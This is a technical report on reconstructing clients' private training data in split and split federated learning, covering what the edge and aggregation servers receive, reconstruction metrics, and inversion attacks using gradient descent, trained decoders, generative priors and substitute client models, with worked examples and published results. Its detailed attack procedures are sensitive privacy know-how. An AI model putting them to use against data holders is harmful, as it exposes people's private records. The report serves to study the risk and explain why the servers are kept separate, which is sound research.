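# Reconstructing Private Training Data in Split Learning, and Why the Aggregation and Training Servers Are Kept Apart

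## What does each server see in split federated learning?

Split federated learning trains one neural network on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. A client might be a hospital or a phone. Each client runs the first few layers of the network on its own records, and a more powerful machine, the edge server, runs the remaining layers. Another machine, the fed server, periodically averages the clients' layers so that they all continue from the same version. The raw records stay with the clients, but the numbers that clients send out derive from those records, and someone with enough of these numbers can sometimes reconstruct the original picture or sentence. How hard this is depends largely on which numbers each server receives.

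A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its input with a set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations, which change with every input, while the weights are part of the model and don't depend on the input. To train the network, a program compares its final output with the correct answer, called the label, and computes a number called the loss, which is larger when the output is worse. The program then works backwards from the last layer to the first to compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. It uses them to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program can also compute gradients for activations, and split training depends on these.

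Federated learning is the older of the two methods that split federated learning combines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on the photographs and typed text on people's phones without uploading either. In their method a central server sends the current model to a selection of clients, each client trains it for a while on its own data, and the server replaces the model with a weighted average of what comes back:

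w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights that client k sends back, nₖ for the number of examples that client holds, and n for the total. The server receives a full set of weights from each client but none of its examples. What it receives can still reveal a lot about the data. McMahan and colleagues noted that if the inputs are lists of the words a person has used, and the client sends the gradient over all its data, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the person typed. Federated learning also requires a lot of computation from each client, which has to train the entire network.

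Split learning removes most of that cost. In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) divide the network between client and server at one layer, called the cut layer. The client computes everything up to the cut and sends the server its activations, known as smashed data, along with the labels. The server computes the rest, works backwards as far as the cut and returns the gradient there, and the client finishes the backward pass. The arithmetic is the same as on a single machine, so accuracy should not suffer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Gupta and Raskar measured 92.43% accuracy for split training and 92.45% for training on a single machine. In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) reported that with 100 clients training on CIFAR-10, each client did about 0.15 trillion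 arithmetic operations, against 29.4 trillion under federated learning. Split learning did not always reduce traffic. In a comparison on a similar image set, it moved 6 GB per client with 100 clients, twice as much as federated learning, and 1.2 GB per client with 500 clients, half as much as federated learning.

In this original form the clients take turns training, and each Alice starts from the first-layer weights that the previous Alice left. Gupta and Raskar had the clients encrypt these weights before storing them with Bob or a third party. They already recognized the weakness this report examines, which is that Bob could build a decoder for the smashed data if Alice revealed her current weights.

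Taking turns is slow because all but one of the clients sit idle at any moment. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) replaced the relay with parallel training and used federated averaging to synchronize the clients' layers. With several clients, it ran four to six times faster than split learning, and its accuracy stayed close to split learning's. On photographs of skin lesions, with five clients, one network reached 79% accuracy with SplitFed, 79.1% with split learning and 77.5% with federated learning. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network reached 62.6% with SplitFed and 69.4% with federated learning, while a larger one failed to train with either SplitFed or split learning.

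### One round of SplitFed

Write x for a batch of private inputs, y for their labels and w for the weights of the client sub-model, meaning the layers that run on the client. The smashed data are then

z = f(x; w)

where f is the computation that the client's layers carry out. Write v for the weights of the edge server's layers and g for their computation. Thapa and colleagues call the edge server the main server. Leaving aside the noise they optionally add for protection, a round goes as follows.

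1. The fed server has sent the same w to every client. Each client takes a batch x from its own data and computes z = f(x; w). All clients do this at the same time.
2. Each client sends z and y to the edge server.
3. The edge server finishes the forward pass, ŷ = g(z; v), and computes the loss L from ŷ and y. It works backwards through its own layers, which gives it the gradients for v and, at the last step, the gradient for the smashed data, ∂L/∂z.
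4. The edge server returns ∂L/∂z to the client that sent z.
5. The client carries on backwards through its own layers. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂w = (∂z/∂w)ᵀ ∂L/∂z. The client updates its weights, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size.
6. After one or more passes over its data, each client k sends its updated sub-model wₖ to the fed server.
7. The fed server computes the weighted average Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ, the same formula as in federated learning, and sends the result to every client as the new w.

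Thapa and colleagues tried two ways of updating the edge server's own layers. In one, the server processes all clients in parallel and averages the results. In the other, it processes them one after another in random order. The clients' part of the round is the same in both.

Later systems keep this order and change how often the averaging happens. In *HASFL* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), clients and the edge server exchange smashed data and gradients every round, but clients upload their sub-models only once every several rounds, to save bandwidth. Between uploads, the sub-models diverge because each client trains on different data. In *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency* (Mu and Shen, 2025), clients also send smashed data less often. They attach a small extra network to the cut layer, compute a loss locally and update without waiting for a gradient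 from the server. A single server both trains the remaining layers and averages the clients' sub-models, though Mu and Shen add that different servers can take these roles where privacy is a concern.

### Keeping the labels on the client

In the basic protocol, the edge server receives every label. For a hospital, the label may be the diagnosis, which can be as sensitive as the scan. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a U-shaped split that avoids this by cutting the network in two places. The client keeps the first and last layers, and the server runs only the middle ones.

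The client computes z = f(x; w) as before and sends only z. The server runs its middle layers and sends back their output. The client runs the last layers and computes the loss using its own labels. For the backward pass, the client sends the server the gradient at the second cut. The server backpropagates through the middle layers and returns ∂L/∂z, which the client uses to compute the gradients for its first layers. Thapa and colleagues note that SplitFed can also work this way.

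The edge server no longer receives the labels y, but it still receives the smashed data z for every batch. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) surveys the published attacks and concludes that the U-shaped split does not offer sufficient protection, because activations and gradients still cross between the parties. *Guarding the Middle* (2026), which builds a defence for the U-shaped version of split federated learning, accordingly concentrates on making the smashed data harder to invert. The labels are not entirely safe either, because some of the attacks in the survey guess a label by working out which candidate would have produced the observed gradient, and the client in a U-shaped split sends the server a gradient of this kind.

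### Who receives what

The table sets out what reaches each party when everyone follows the SplitFed protocol with separate servers.

| Party | Receives | Already holds or computes | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge server | Smashed data z from every client, for every batch; labels y (in the U-shaped split, a gradient from the client's last layers instead) | Its own layers and their weights v; the gradient ∂L/∂z | Raw inputs x; the client sub-models |
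| Fed server | Each client's updated sub-model wₖ, every round or every few rounds | The averaged sub-model w | x, y and z; the edge server's weights v |
| Client | The gradient ∂L/∂z for its own batches; the averaged sub-model w | Its own x, y, z and wₖ | v; other clients' data, smashed data and individual sub-models |

Recovering x from z means inverting f, and anyone who has the layer structure and the weights w can compute f for any input. The edge server has the outputs of f but not the weights, while the fed server has the weights but no outputs to invert. Lin and colleagues give this as the reason the two servers usually belong to separate parties. If the servers pooled their records, the weights would exactly match the outputs for the first batch after each averaging, because every client is then running the version the fed server just sent.

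Every client also holds w, because each receives the averaged sub-model. A single client could therefore give the edge server a close copy of the function that all the other clients are running. The edge server could also get this copy by enrolling a client of its own.

The edge server may also have more information than the table shows. In HASFL it initialises the whole model and decides where to cut it, so it has the structure and starting weights of the client sub-models. HASFL also lets clients cut at different depths. For clients with an early cut, the edge server runs some layers that clients with a later cut run themselves, and the fed server averages both versions of those layers. The edge server therefore regularly holds an averaged copy of part of the later-cutting clients' sub-models, but not of the layers before the earliest cut.

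### Kinds of attacker

An honest-but-curious server, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol exactly but tries to infer private data from what it receives. Thapa and colleagues assume that both of SplitFed's servers are honest-but-curious, and that the servers and clients do not collude by pooling what they hold. Clients cannot notice an honest-but-curious attack because training runs as it normally would.

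A malicious server departs from the protocol. The obvious place to do this is step 4 of the round, because the client applies whatever gradient it receives. Shabbir and colleagues note that split learning has no robust way to verify that training is proceeding as agreed. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) showed that a malicious server can exploit these weaknesses to steer the client's layers into a state from which it can infer the client's data.

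Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The usual terms come from work such as *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019), which studied trained networks split between a device and a cloud server. The cut and the smashed data are the same as in training. In the paper's white-box setting, the attacker knows the structure and weights of the client's layers and needs neither training data nor access to the device. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks the weights but can run chosen inputs through the client's layers and see the resulting activations. In the query-free setting, the attacker lacks the weights and cannot run inputs through those layers.

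An edge server acting alone is in the query-free position, though it sometimes also knows the layer structure. It is in the white-box position if it colludes with the fed server or with one client, as is a single server that handles both training and aggregation.

Attackers with less access to the model make up for it with knowledge of the data. Every version of He and colleagues' query-free attack assumes that the attacker knows at least the general distribution of the training data. In practice, this means having auxiliary data, which resemble the private data but do not include them. *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes attackers with no data, those with data from a similar distribution (the attacker knows, say, that the private set contains human faces), and those with data from the same distribution (images of the particular person).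 The difference matters when comparing results, because an attack that needs other photographs of the victim is a smaller threat than one that can use photographs of any faces. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) assumes a fairly weak attacker. Its edge server does not know the structure of the client's layers, and the server's auxiliary images come from the same domain as the private ones but typically follow a different distribution.

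### Measuring a reconstruction

Most experiments on these attacks use images, because it is easy to put the original and the reconstruction side by side. Write x̂ for the reconstruction of an image x with N pixel values. The simplest measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between matching pixels:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

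PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, either 255 or 1 depending on how the image is stored. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. A successful attack has a low MSE and a high PSNR.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure instead of individual pixels:

SSIM = [(2μμ̂ + c₁)(2σₓₓ̂ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ̂² + c₁)(σ² + σ̂² + c₂)]

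Here μ and μ̂ are the mean pixel values of the two images, σ² and σ̂² are their variances, and σₓₓ̂ is their covariance, which is large when the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. *PRECODE* (2021) gives their usual values as (0.01 R)² and (0.03 R)², where R is the range of pixel values. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. The score can be negative, though many papers treat it as ranging from 0 to 1.

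These measures can disagree sharply. If every pixel of an image with average brightness 0.5 is made 0.1 brighter, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is only 20 decibels, which would normally count as a mediocre reconstruction. Yet the SSIM is a near-perfect 0.98 or so, and a person in the picture is as recognisable as before. A useless reconstruction can also score well. If a handwritten digit covers a tenth of a black square, an entirely black reconstruction gets nine pixels in ten exactly right but shows no digit. *LightSplit* (2026), which tests a defence for split learning, therefore also reports its scores with the background masked out for images of this sort.

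Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested how well scores such as SSIM match human judgement. They reconstructed images from 14 image classifiers, had five people judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable, and ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked. They compared this ranking with those from the automatic measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.56 for the best automatic measure they tried, which compares whole sets of images instead of pairs. So a model that looks safer by SSIM may well leak more that a person can recognise. The attacks used gradients, not smashed data, so the exact figures may not carry over to split learning. But the researchers' explanation for the mismatch, that the usual measures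 compare pixels or small patches and ignore what the picture shows, does carry over.

Wen and colleagues found no consensus on how to score reconstructions. One option is to test directly whether a reconstruction reveals the information that should stay private. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) reports PSNR and SSIM, and also runs face-recognition software on the reconstructions to see whether it can match them to the right person. Sun and colleagues tried something similar with image classifiers, counting a reconstruction as a leak if the classifier could name what was in it. This measure's correlation with human judgement rose to 0.70 with a classifier that was 82% accurate on normal images, but was 0.50 with one that was 65% accurate, so the quality of such a test depends on the accuracy of the recognition software.

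## How does a server with both the client sub-model and the activations recover the input?

With given weights, the client's layers always produce the same output for the same input. A server that holds those weights can therefore test any guess about the private input by running it through the layers and comparing the result with the smashed data the client sent.

### A layer small enough to solve by hand

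Suppose the client's only layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the private input is x = (3, 1). Each row produces one activation:

z₁ = 1·3 + 0·1 = 3
z₂ = 1·3 + 1·1 = 4
z₃ = 0·3 + 2·1 = 2

The client sends z = (3, 4, 2). A server that knows W gets x₁ = 3 from the first row and 2x₂ = 2 from the third, so x₂ = 1. These values also satisfy the second row, since 3 + 1 = 4. The server recovers the input exactly, without any other examples of the client's data.

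A server without W can't recover the input even here. If the columns of W were swapped, the input (1, 3) would produce the same z, so the server couldn't tell which of the two inputs the client had.

Real client sub-models have several layers with non-linear steps between them, so the server cannot solve for the input row by row. It can instead start with a guess and improve it gradually. In the example, a first guess of (0, 0) gives activations (0, 0, 0), whose squared distance from z is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29. The gradient of that distance with respect to the guess is (−14, −16). Moving against the gradient with a step size of 0.1 gives (1.4, 1.6) and cuts the distance to 5. The next step gives (1.92, 1.32) and a distance of about 2.2, and further steps approach (3, 1). This is the procedure that trains a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

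### Gradient descent on a guessed image

He and colleagues applied this to image classifiers in 2019. Their white-box attack looks for the image x̂ that minimises

‖f(x̂; w) − z‖² + λ TV(x̂)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations of the guess and the smashed data. The second is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x̂) = Σᵢⱼ (|x̂ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x̂ᵢ,ⱼ|² + |x̂ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x̂ᵢ,ⱼ|²)^(β/2)

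Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel. Total variation is low for an image made of smooth regions, as most photographs are, and high for random speckle. When many different images would produce nearly the same activations, the term favours the ones that look natural. He and colleagues set β to 1, so a sharp edge adds no more to the total variation than the same change spread over many pixels, and this preserves the outlines of objects.

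The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the client runs only a few layers, the activations determine the image and λ can be small. After many layers, the activations contain less information about individual pixels, so the attacker has to rely more on general knowledge of what images look like. *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge–Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2020), a later version of the work, set λ to 0 for every cut before the first fully connected layer (one in which each output depends on every input) and to 0.1 after it. So matching the activations was enough on its own at the cuts that systems commonly use.

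The attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5.
2. Run the image through the client's layers and compute the two terms.
3. Work backwards through the same layers to get the gradient for each pixel.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
5. Repeat, 500 times with a step size of 0.01 for cuts near the input, or 5,000 times with a step size of 0.001 for deeper ones.

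Steps 2 and 3 both need the client's weights.

He and colleagues tried the attack on two networks. One was LeNet, a small classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The other classified CIFAR-10 photographs with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so each activation depends only on a small patch. With the cut after the first convolutional layer, the reconstructions were almost perfect, at 39.7 decibels and an SSIM of 0.997 on MNIST and 37.6 decibels and 0.996 on CIFAR-10. With the cut after the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the scores were 19.5 decibels and 0.694, and the pictures still looked good. With the cut after the sixth, the scores fell to 13.4 decibels and 0.163, and the pictures were hardly recognisable.

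The researchers treated reconstructions with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable. In their later paper, they also count any reconstruction with a PSNR above 10 decibels as good, which seems too lenient because the barely recognisable images from the sixth layer would pass.

### Training a decoder

Gradient descent has to start again for every image. A server that holds the sub-model has a second option, which He and colleagues call the inverse network. It collects images of its own, x₁ to xₘ, runs them through the client's layers, and so obtains m pairs of activations and images. It then trains a new network g, a decoder, to turn the activations back into the images by minimising

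(1/m) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ; w)) − xᵢ‖²

After that, one pass through g reconstructs any image whose smashed data the server receives. He and colleagues designed this attack for someone who can only query the client's layers, but a server with the weights can produce the same pairs itself and get the same results. The table compares the two methods by PSNR in decibels, then SSIM.

| Data and position of the cut | Gradient descent on the image | Decoder trained on similar images | Decoder trained on random noise |
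|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first convolutional layer | 39.7 / 0.997 | 40.7 / 0.995 | 14.8 / 0.719 |
| MNIST, second | 15.1 / 0.600 | 20.8 / 0.805 | 7.7 / 0.431 |
| CIFAR-10, first | 37.6 / 0.996 | 49.0 / 0.999 | 48.6 / 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, fourth | 19.5 / 0.694 | 19.4 / 0.680 | 12.8 / 0.293 |
| CIFAR-10, sixth | 13.4 / 0.163 | 14.0 / 0.220 | 12.4 / 0.044 |

A decoder does as well as gradient descent or better if the server has suitable images. Using the clients' own training images instead of different images from the same distribution made little difference at most cuts. Without suitable images, the decoder fails at the deeper cuts and gradient descent is the better choice.

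*ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) applied the decoder attack to split federated learning. The network was VGG-11, a standard image classifier, cut after its second layer and trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The server averaged the clients' sub-models itself and used the validation images as auxiliary data. It reconstructed the clients' training images with a mean squared error of 0.005, or a peak signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 23 decibels. Li, Rakin and colleagues found gradient descent on the image weaker and reported it in the supplementary material.

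They also varied the size of the decoder. The smallest needed 3.6 million arithmetic operations per image and the largest 76.2 million, compared with 21.5 million for the client's layers. On one network trained to hide its inputs, the smallest decoder had an error of 0.051 and the best of the four had an error of 0.019. A server has plenty of computing power, so a test that uses only a small decoder can make a system look much safer than it is.

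Some recent threat models are imprecise about what this attack requires. *Guarding the Middle* assumes a server that knows the architecture of the client's layers, but its formula for training the decoder runs the attacker's own data through those layers, which also requires their weights. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which tests a defence for medical images, trains decoders on activations saved in the first round of training, paired with the original images. A real server wouldn't have the clients' originals and would have to make its pairs from other images, so this test favors the attacker.

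### What the client's layers destroy

Both methods get worse with depth because the client's layers discard information. For example, many networks apply a ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (−3, 1), the toy layer computes (−3, −2, 2), and the ReLU turns this into (0, 0, 2). The server can still work out that x₂ = 1, but it learns only that x₁ is −1 or less.

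Pooling replaces a group of activations with a single number, often the largest. Taking the largest of (3, 4, 2) leaves only the 4, which the inputs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) would all produce. A narrow layer has a similar effect. If W had only its middle row, the server could recover only the sum x₁ + x₂ = 4.

Recovery depends on how many independent numbers reach the server, compared with the number in the input. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, while the VGG-11 clients in *ResSFL* sent 8,192 activations per image. Some were zeros and many were redundant, but the server still had more equations than unknowns, which helps to explain the low error. When Li, Rakin and colleagues cut the number of channels (the separate grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces) from 128 to 8, the best decoder's error rose from 0.005 to 0.013, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.5% to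 63.4%.

Fully connected layers are also hard to invert. He et al. saw reconstruction quality drop sharply at the first one in LeNet, which they attributed to the layer mixing the whole image together and having far fewer outputs than inputs. They tested this with their query-free attack, but the explanation also applies to a server that has the weights. Clients rarely run these layers, though, because they come at the end of the network.

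When the activations have lost too much information about the input, an image that matches them perfectly may not be the right one. In *MAUI* (2025), searches for an image that matched the final features of ResNet50, a deep image classifier, returned wrong pictures even with the total variation term.

### Filling the gaps with a generative model

Total variation encodes very little knowledge about images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAN You See Me?*, replaced it with a StyleGAN, a network that has learned from a large collection of pictures to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic new one. Their attack, GLASS, searches over the codes instead of the pixels. Writing G for the generator and u for the code, it minimises

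‖f(G(u); w) − z‖² + penalties

so that every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The search has two stages. The first explores the ordinary codes, with a penalty that keeps them close to the distribution on which the generator trained. The second converts the best code into ten separate ones, each controlling a different level of detail, and refines them. GLASS uses 20,000 steps per image.

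The target was ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier, trained to rate the attractiveness of celebrity faces at 64 × 64 pixels. The StyleGAN was trained on photographs of other people's faces, not the victims'. At deep cuts the search tended to settle on a poor answer, so GLASS++ trains an encoder that maps the smashed data to a good starting code. With the cut at the third of the network's six blocks, GLASS++ reached an SSIM of 0.833, against 0.685 for a plain decoder.

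Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, improved on GLASS by also adjusting the generator's internal activations, block by block, within a limit that keeps the result realistic. On the same kind of faces, at three cuts of increasing depth, their method scored SSIMs of 0.945, 0.857 and 0.697, compared with 0.885, 0.801 and 0.636 for GLASS and 0.731, 0.603 and 0.310 for the 2019 gradient descent method. The plain decoder scored 0.642 at the deepest cut, slightly higher than GLASS, so using a generator does not always beat the simpler method.

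It also doesn't help equally with every kind of picture. Qiu and colleagues' method scored only 0.362, 0.256 and 0.162 on CINIC-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Faces share a layout that a generator can learn thoroughly, but photographs of ten different kinds of object have much less in common.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) steers each step towards an image whose activations match the smashed data. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to attack CLIP ViT-B/16, a widely used vision network with 12 transformer layers. The network divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches, and each layer describes every patch with 768 numbers. Each layer therefore outputs 150,528 numbers, as many as there are colour values in the picture. That may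 be one reason why even the last layer can be inverted.

After layer 12, DRAG scored 0.674 on a multi-scale version of SSIM, against 0.388 for the 2019 gradient descent method and 0.240 for GLASS. A plain decoder scored higher, at 0.744. But when Lei and colleagues used another vision network to compare the content of the original and the reconstruction, DRAG scored 0.933 and the decoder 0.666. The decoder seems to get the layout right but lose detail, which the diffusion model fills in convincingly.

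Some of that detail comes from the generator rather than the client. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on pictures of bedrooms, DRAG's score at layer 12 fell to 0.396, barely above the 2019 method. A realistic reconstruction from a deep layer may therefore show the right kind of scene with made-up details. At the early cuts that most clients use, the generator adds much less. After the third layer, the bedroom model scored 0.949 and Stable Diffusion scored 0.950.

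Lei and colleagues also point out that many systems now build on public vision networks and keep their weights frozen. A server can download such a network, so it has white-box access without receiving sub-models from clients.

### From finished networks to training

Most of these experiments, including those of He and colleagues and the attacks with generative models, targeted inference, when the network had finished training and the client was using it on new inputs. The attack also applies during training because it needs only the function f, the weights w and the activations z. Each training batch supplies a z computed with a particular w, and later changes to the weights don't affect the search.

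During training, the server gets many chances to recover the same image, because each record passes through the network once per epoch (a full pass over the data). Li, Rakin and colleagues stress that a defence for training therefore has to hold at every epoch, whereas a defence for inference only has to protect the final network. When they trained networks from scratch to resist inversion, the resistance built up slowly and left the early epochs exposed.

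A server that averages the sub-models also sees how each client's weights have changed. In the federated learning attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the attacker adjusts made-up inputs and labels until their gradients match those the client sent. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) notes that a server that also has the activations can combine gradient matching with activation matching.

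Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations using the average and spread of the whole batch, complicates recovery. During training, it makes each image's activations depend slightly on the other images in the batch. The server receives the activations of the entire batch, so it can search for all the images together, though this makes the search larger.

### Which batches the server can match exactly

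The client's weights change after every batch, but the averaging server receives them only every round or every few rounds, so its copy might seem to always be out of date.

However, the copy is exact for the first batch after each averaging, because every client has just restarted from the average that the server sent. This point and the rest of the argument are inferred from the protocol, not from experiments.

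Over a long training run, these first batches can cover most of a client's data. If a client has 5,000 records in batches of 100 and shuffles them every epoch, each record has a 1 in 50 chance of landing in an epoch's first batch. Li, Rakin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, with averaging at the start of each. Under that schedule, the chance that a given record lands in a first batch at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If averaging happened only every fifth epoch, the chance would still be 55%.

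The server may also be able to follow the weights beyond the first batch. To update its layers, a client uses the gradient ∂L/∂z, which the server computed and sent, together with its own input. If the server has already recovered the input, it can repeat the update itself. For the toy layer, the gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) xᵀ

Suppose the server sent ∂L/∂z = (1, 0, −1) and the client's step size is 0.1. With x = (3, 1), the rows of W become (0.7, −0.1), (1, 1) and (0.3, 2.1). If the next private input is (2, 5), the client sends (0.9, 7, 11.1). A server that still used the old W would get a best fit of about (1.1, 5.6), while a server that had applied the same update to its copy of W would recover (2, 5) exactly.

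The server would also need to know the client's step size and update rule, which are often part of the agreed protocol. In a real network the recovered images are only approximate, so the server's copy of the weights would gradually drift from the client's. The server can correct this error when the client next uploads its sub-model. The uploaded weights are also only one update later than the ones that produced the last batch before the upload.

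## Can a server recover the data from the activations alone?

An edge server without help from the fed server or a client does not have the client sub-model's weights. It receives the smashed data and, in the basic protocol, the labels. The smashed data alone do not determine the input, because many combinations of weights and inputs produce the same activations. But the server also holds the remaining layers, which train together with the client's, and it usually knows other things, such as the design of the network or the kind of images the clients hold. Several attacks use this knowledge to narrow down the possible inputs, and the best of them reconstruct recognisable images without interfering with the training.

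### Why many inputs fit the same activations

In the toy layer, W has rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the private input is (3, 1), and the client sends (3, 4, 2). Swapping the columns of W gives the rows (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the input (1, 3) then produces the same activations. The swap is only one of infinitely many possibilities. For any invertible matrix A,

(WA)(A⁻¹x) = Wx

For example, halving the first column of W and doubling the first input number leaves z unchanged, so the input could also be (6, 1).

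Collecting more activations doesn't help, because the swapped weights fit every activation from this layer as well as the correct weights do. For example, if the next private input is (2, 5), the client sends (2, 7, 10), and the swapped weights produce the same numbers from (5, 2).

Convolutional layers leave less freedom, because a filter uses the same weights at every position and the server cannot rearrange pixels at will. It still cannot tell the colours apart. If someone exchanged the red and blue weights in every first-layer filter and the red and blue values in the image, the activations would not change. A photograph and its negative can also be indistinguishable. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a filter with weights a and an added constant b satisfies

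a·x + b = (−a)·(1 − x) + (b + Σa)

Away from the image's edges, a filter with the signs of its weights flipped and a different constant gives the same output for a photograph's negative as the original filter gives for the photograph. The two images also have the same total variation, so a preference for smooth images doesn't help the server distinguish them.

A server that knows something about the data can tell which W is the true one. Suppose it has similar records from other people, in which the first number is usually near 3 and the second near 1. It runs a typical record, (2.8, 1.2), through both versions of the toy layer. The true W gives (2.8, 4, 2.4), close to what the client sends. The swapped W gives (1.2, 4, 5.6), which is much further off, so the server can rule out the swap.

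The server can also use its own layers to check a guess at the client's weights. Those layers learned to classify the real client's activations, so they will often misclassify activations from a model with the wrong weights.

### A stand-in for the client's layers

The query-free attack that He and colleagues described in 2019 relies on this second check. The server builds its own version of the client's layers, f̃, and uses it wherever a white-box attacker would use the real layers. Later papers call this stand-in a pseudo-client, a substitute client or a simulator.

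To train the stand-in, the server needs labelled images from the same distribution as the client's. It connects f̃ to its own layers g, keeps their weights v fixed, and adjusts f̃ to minimise

(1/m) Σᵢ CrossEntropy(g(f̃(xᵢ); v), yᵢ)

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Once g predicts the right labels from f̃'s activations, those activations may resemble the real client's. The server then runs the 2019 gradient descent on a guessed image, with f̃ in place of f.

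He and colleagues tried the attack with and without knowledge of the client's layer structure. The table gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM, for an attacker who has different images from the same distribution.

| Data and position of the cut | Structure known | Structure unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first convolutional layer | 21.5 / 0.912 | 17.9 / 0.695 |
| MNIST, second | 9.3 / 0.465 | 8.0 / 0.323 |
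| CIFAR-10, first | 21.5 / 0.915 | 13.1 / 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10, fourth | 11.5 / 0.172 | 11.3 / 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, sixth | 12.0 / 0.010 | 11.5 / 0.079 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack works only at the first layer, and only if the attacker knows the structure or has the clients' actual training images. When the attacker did not know the structure, the SSIM at the first layer was 0.634 with those images and 0.155 with different ones. He et al.'s conclusion that an attacker does not need the actual training images therefore holds only when the attacker knows the structure.

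The weakness is that a label carries little information about a picture. From each labelled image, the server learns only which of ten classes g should output, while the smashed data contain thousands of numbers, and g assigns many different activations to the same class. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports an experiment in which three networks were trained to detect smiles, using identical settings but different random starting weights. Maps of which parts of a face influenced each network clearly differed, so two networks that do the same job can process an image in different ways.

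He et al. also attacked a network that was already trained. During training, the client's weights change after every batch, so a substitute for the client's network has to change with them.

### Guessing the image and the weights together

The 2019 attack needs labelled images. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, tried to do without any data at all. Their server knows only the architecture of the client's layers. It starts with a random guess at the weights, w̃, and looks for an image and a set of weights that together reproduce the smashed data:

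x̃* = argmin over x̃ of MSE(f(x̃; w̃), z) + λ TV(x̃)

w̃* = argmin over w̃ of MSE(f(x̃; w̃), z)

The server first improves the image for several steps with the weights fixed, then improves the weights with the image fixed, and repeats. Erdoğan and colleagues alternated because updating both at once often gave poor results. They set λ to 0.1 for the first three cuts and 1 for deeper ones. Recovering one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer.

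The attack produces an image and a copy, or clone, of the client's layers. Erdoğan and colleagues tested the clone by connecting it to the server's layers and classifying images the network had not seen. The table gives the reconstruction error (MSE) and the clone's accuracy at each cut after the client's network had finished training. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

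| Depth of the cut | MNIST error | MNIST clone | Fashion-MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST clone | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 97.5% | 0.084 | 86.1% | 0.051 | 58.0% |
| 2 | 0.076 | 95.7% | 0.197 | 84.3% | 0.065 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 0.065 | 93.8% | 0.177 | 81.2% | 0.084 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 0.124 | 76.3% | 0.119 | 66.2% | 0.096 | 43.7% |
| 5 | 0.095 | 65.3% | 0.167 | 11.5% | 0.111 | 46.8% |
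| 6 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 0.152 | 16.1% | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Original network | | 98% | | 88% | | 71% |

At early cuts, the clones are surprisingly good for an attack that uses no data, but the images are less convincing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an entirely black picture has an error of about 0.11 on MNIST and a uniform grey one has an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10, so UnSplit did better than the grey picture on CIFAR-10 only at the first cut. A reconstruction with a high error may still be recognisable, because the wrong brightness or contrast can raise the error without hiding the object. The ambiguity in the weights makes such mistakes likely.

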